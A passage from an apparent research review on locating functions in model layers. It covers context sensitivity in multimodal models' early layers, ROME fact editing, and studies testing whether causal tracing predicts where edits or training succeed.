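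Harwath and colleagues placed 1,000 speech recordings after different texts and images and measured how much the audio tokens' vectors changed. They used CKA, a similarity score that equals 1 when two sets of vectors have the same arrangement. The score stayed above 0.9 until layer 12, then gradually fell. Image tokens also changed little with the preceding text until layer 12. Before that layer, the model processes each recording or image largely independently of what precedes it, as a separate encoder would.

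Insensitivity to context alone doesn't show that the early layers act as an encoder, since layers that did nothing would also be insensitive to it. The researchers therefore probed these layers and found speech content much like that in dedicated speech encoders. On standard encoder tests, the layers were competitive on some tasks but worse than much smaller encoders on others.

They also used 1,142 questions that require both an image and a recording. They processed the text, image and sound in three separate runs up to a given layer, then combined the results and ran the remaining layers on them. Keeping the inputs apart through the early layers didn't reduce accuracy, so the model doesn't need to combine them in those layers.

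These results show why the depth of the located layers depends on architecture. LLaVA's encoder has about two dozen layers, so layer 8 of its language model is roughly the 32nd layer to process the image. In Gemma-4 12B, layer 8 is the eighth. LLaVA tolerates skipping six early layers, but in Gemma this would remove half of the layers that act as its encoder and would probably do far more damage. Expressing depth as a percentage of the language model's layers doesn't solve this, because it leaves out the encoder.

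Two models without encoders can also differ. In Inkling-Small, which has 42 layers, context barely changed the audio tokens until the last layer, where it changed them a lot. That late change can't influence the answer, so the model must combine sound with other inputs mostly at other tokens.

### Editing facts in text models

Research on text models raised doubts about using location as a guide to changing a model several years earlier. Methods such as ROME change a single fact, for example by making a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. They treat a matrix W in one feed-forward module as a memory that returns a value for each key. If k is the key for the Eiffel Tower and v is the value that leads to "Rome", the simplest edit adds

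Δ = (v − Wk)kᵀ / (kᵀk)

so that (W + Δ)k = v. The developers of ROME chose the layer using causal tracing, a form of activation patching that adds noise to the subject's name and restores the original activations at a few layers.

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase et al. (2023) tested whether causal tracing predicted where edits would succeed for each of 652 facts known to the text model GPT-J. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits this model, edits were slightly less successful for facts that causal tracing placed there more strongly (correlation −0.13). At most other layers, the correlation was near zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to only 94.8%.

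ROME succeeded more than 96% of the time at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation in success for causal tracing to explain. Success varied more with other editing methods, but tracing still explained at most an additional 3.2 percentage points of that variation. That maximum came from an artificial task that used the same noisy input as causal tracing.

Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a fact, although only some do. This is plausible because an edit at one layer can add enough evidence for "Rome" to the residual stream to outweigh the evidence for "Paris" from other layers. In their view, causal tracing is used to find where a model carries a fact, which is a different question from where an edit would be most effective.

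#### Later replies

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, tested the reverse inference: whether a successful edit shows that the edited location encodes the behaviour. Earlier work had used probes to find 16 of a text model's 1,024 attention heads that seemed to encode truthfulness, and changing them made the model more truthful. With the original method, the same change at random heads had much less effect. But when Wang and Veitch optimised the changes, 16 random heads often worked as well as the located ones, and both came close to training every layer. Changing just one head also worked as well for five of 24 heads chosen at random.

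Other evidence is mixed. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compared causal tracing with editing success across the layers of two models that write by filling in hidden words. The two measures were closely correlated in LLaDA (0.98) but not in Dream (0.33). These correlations use averages over many facts, so even a high one doesn't show that tracing predicts the best layer for each fact. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) found that causal tracing placed the link between the Eiffel Tower and Paris at layer 12, 16 or 20 depending on the wording of the sentence, so it can't reliably select one layer to edit.

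Work on multimodal models hasn't yet overturned the 2023 result. In *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), editing the traced layers of Gemma 3 succeeded 95.2% of the time, against 94.8% for the last three layers. The traced layers did better on a finer-grained test of whether the edit generalised (75.0 against 70.9), but slightly worse on an equally fine-grained test of whether it left other answers unchanged (17.4 against 19.8).

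Chung, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language Models*, edited spoken facts in Qwen2-Audio and concluded that tracing is a useful guide to where to edit. They compared only the three layers with the strongest tracing results in each setting, and the top-ranked layer gave the best edit in only two of the four settings. Testing layers that tracing ranked low would show whether tracing helps in choosing which layers to edit.

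### Whether the multimodal results conflict with this history

The restricted training results are compatible with those of Hase and colleagues, because the two studies tested different predictions. Hase and colleagues asked whether tracing could pick the best layer for each fact, while Palacios and colleagues asked whether training one broad range of layers, chosen for the whole model, worked well with hundreds of thousands of examples. Depth mattered on average in both studies.

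The multimodal evidence also fits well with the explanation that many layers could do the task. OneVision's outer layers learned almost as much as its middle ones, Bunny learned best when the trained layers were spread over the whole stack, and LTU worked with audio in only the last quarter of its layers. Billa's emotion training showed that even a large improvement from training doesn't identify where the original problem was.

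A closer multimodal counterpart to the 2023 study would measure how much performance drops when each of many windows of layers is ablated, and how much it improves when that window is trained, across several models. Researchers could then check whether a model's own ablation curve predicts the best window to train better than a fixed rule, such as always training the layers just before the middle. If the fixed rule did as well, developers would not need to locate layers before training. Palacios and colleagues measured both effects in LLaVA and OneVision, but two models are too few to tell.
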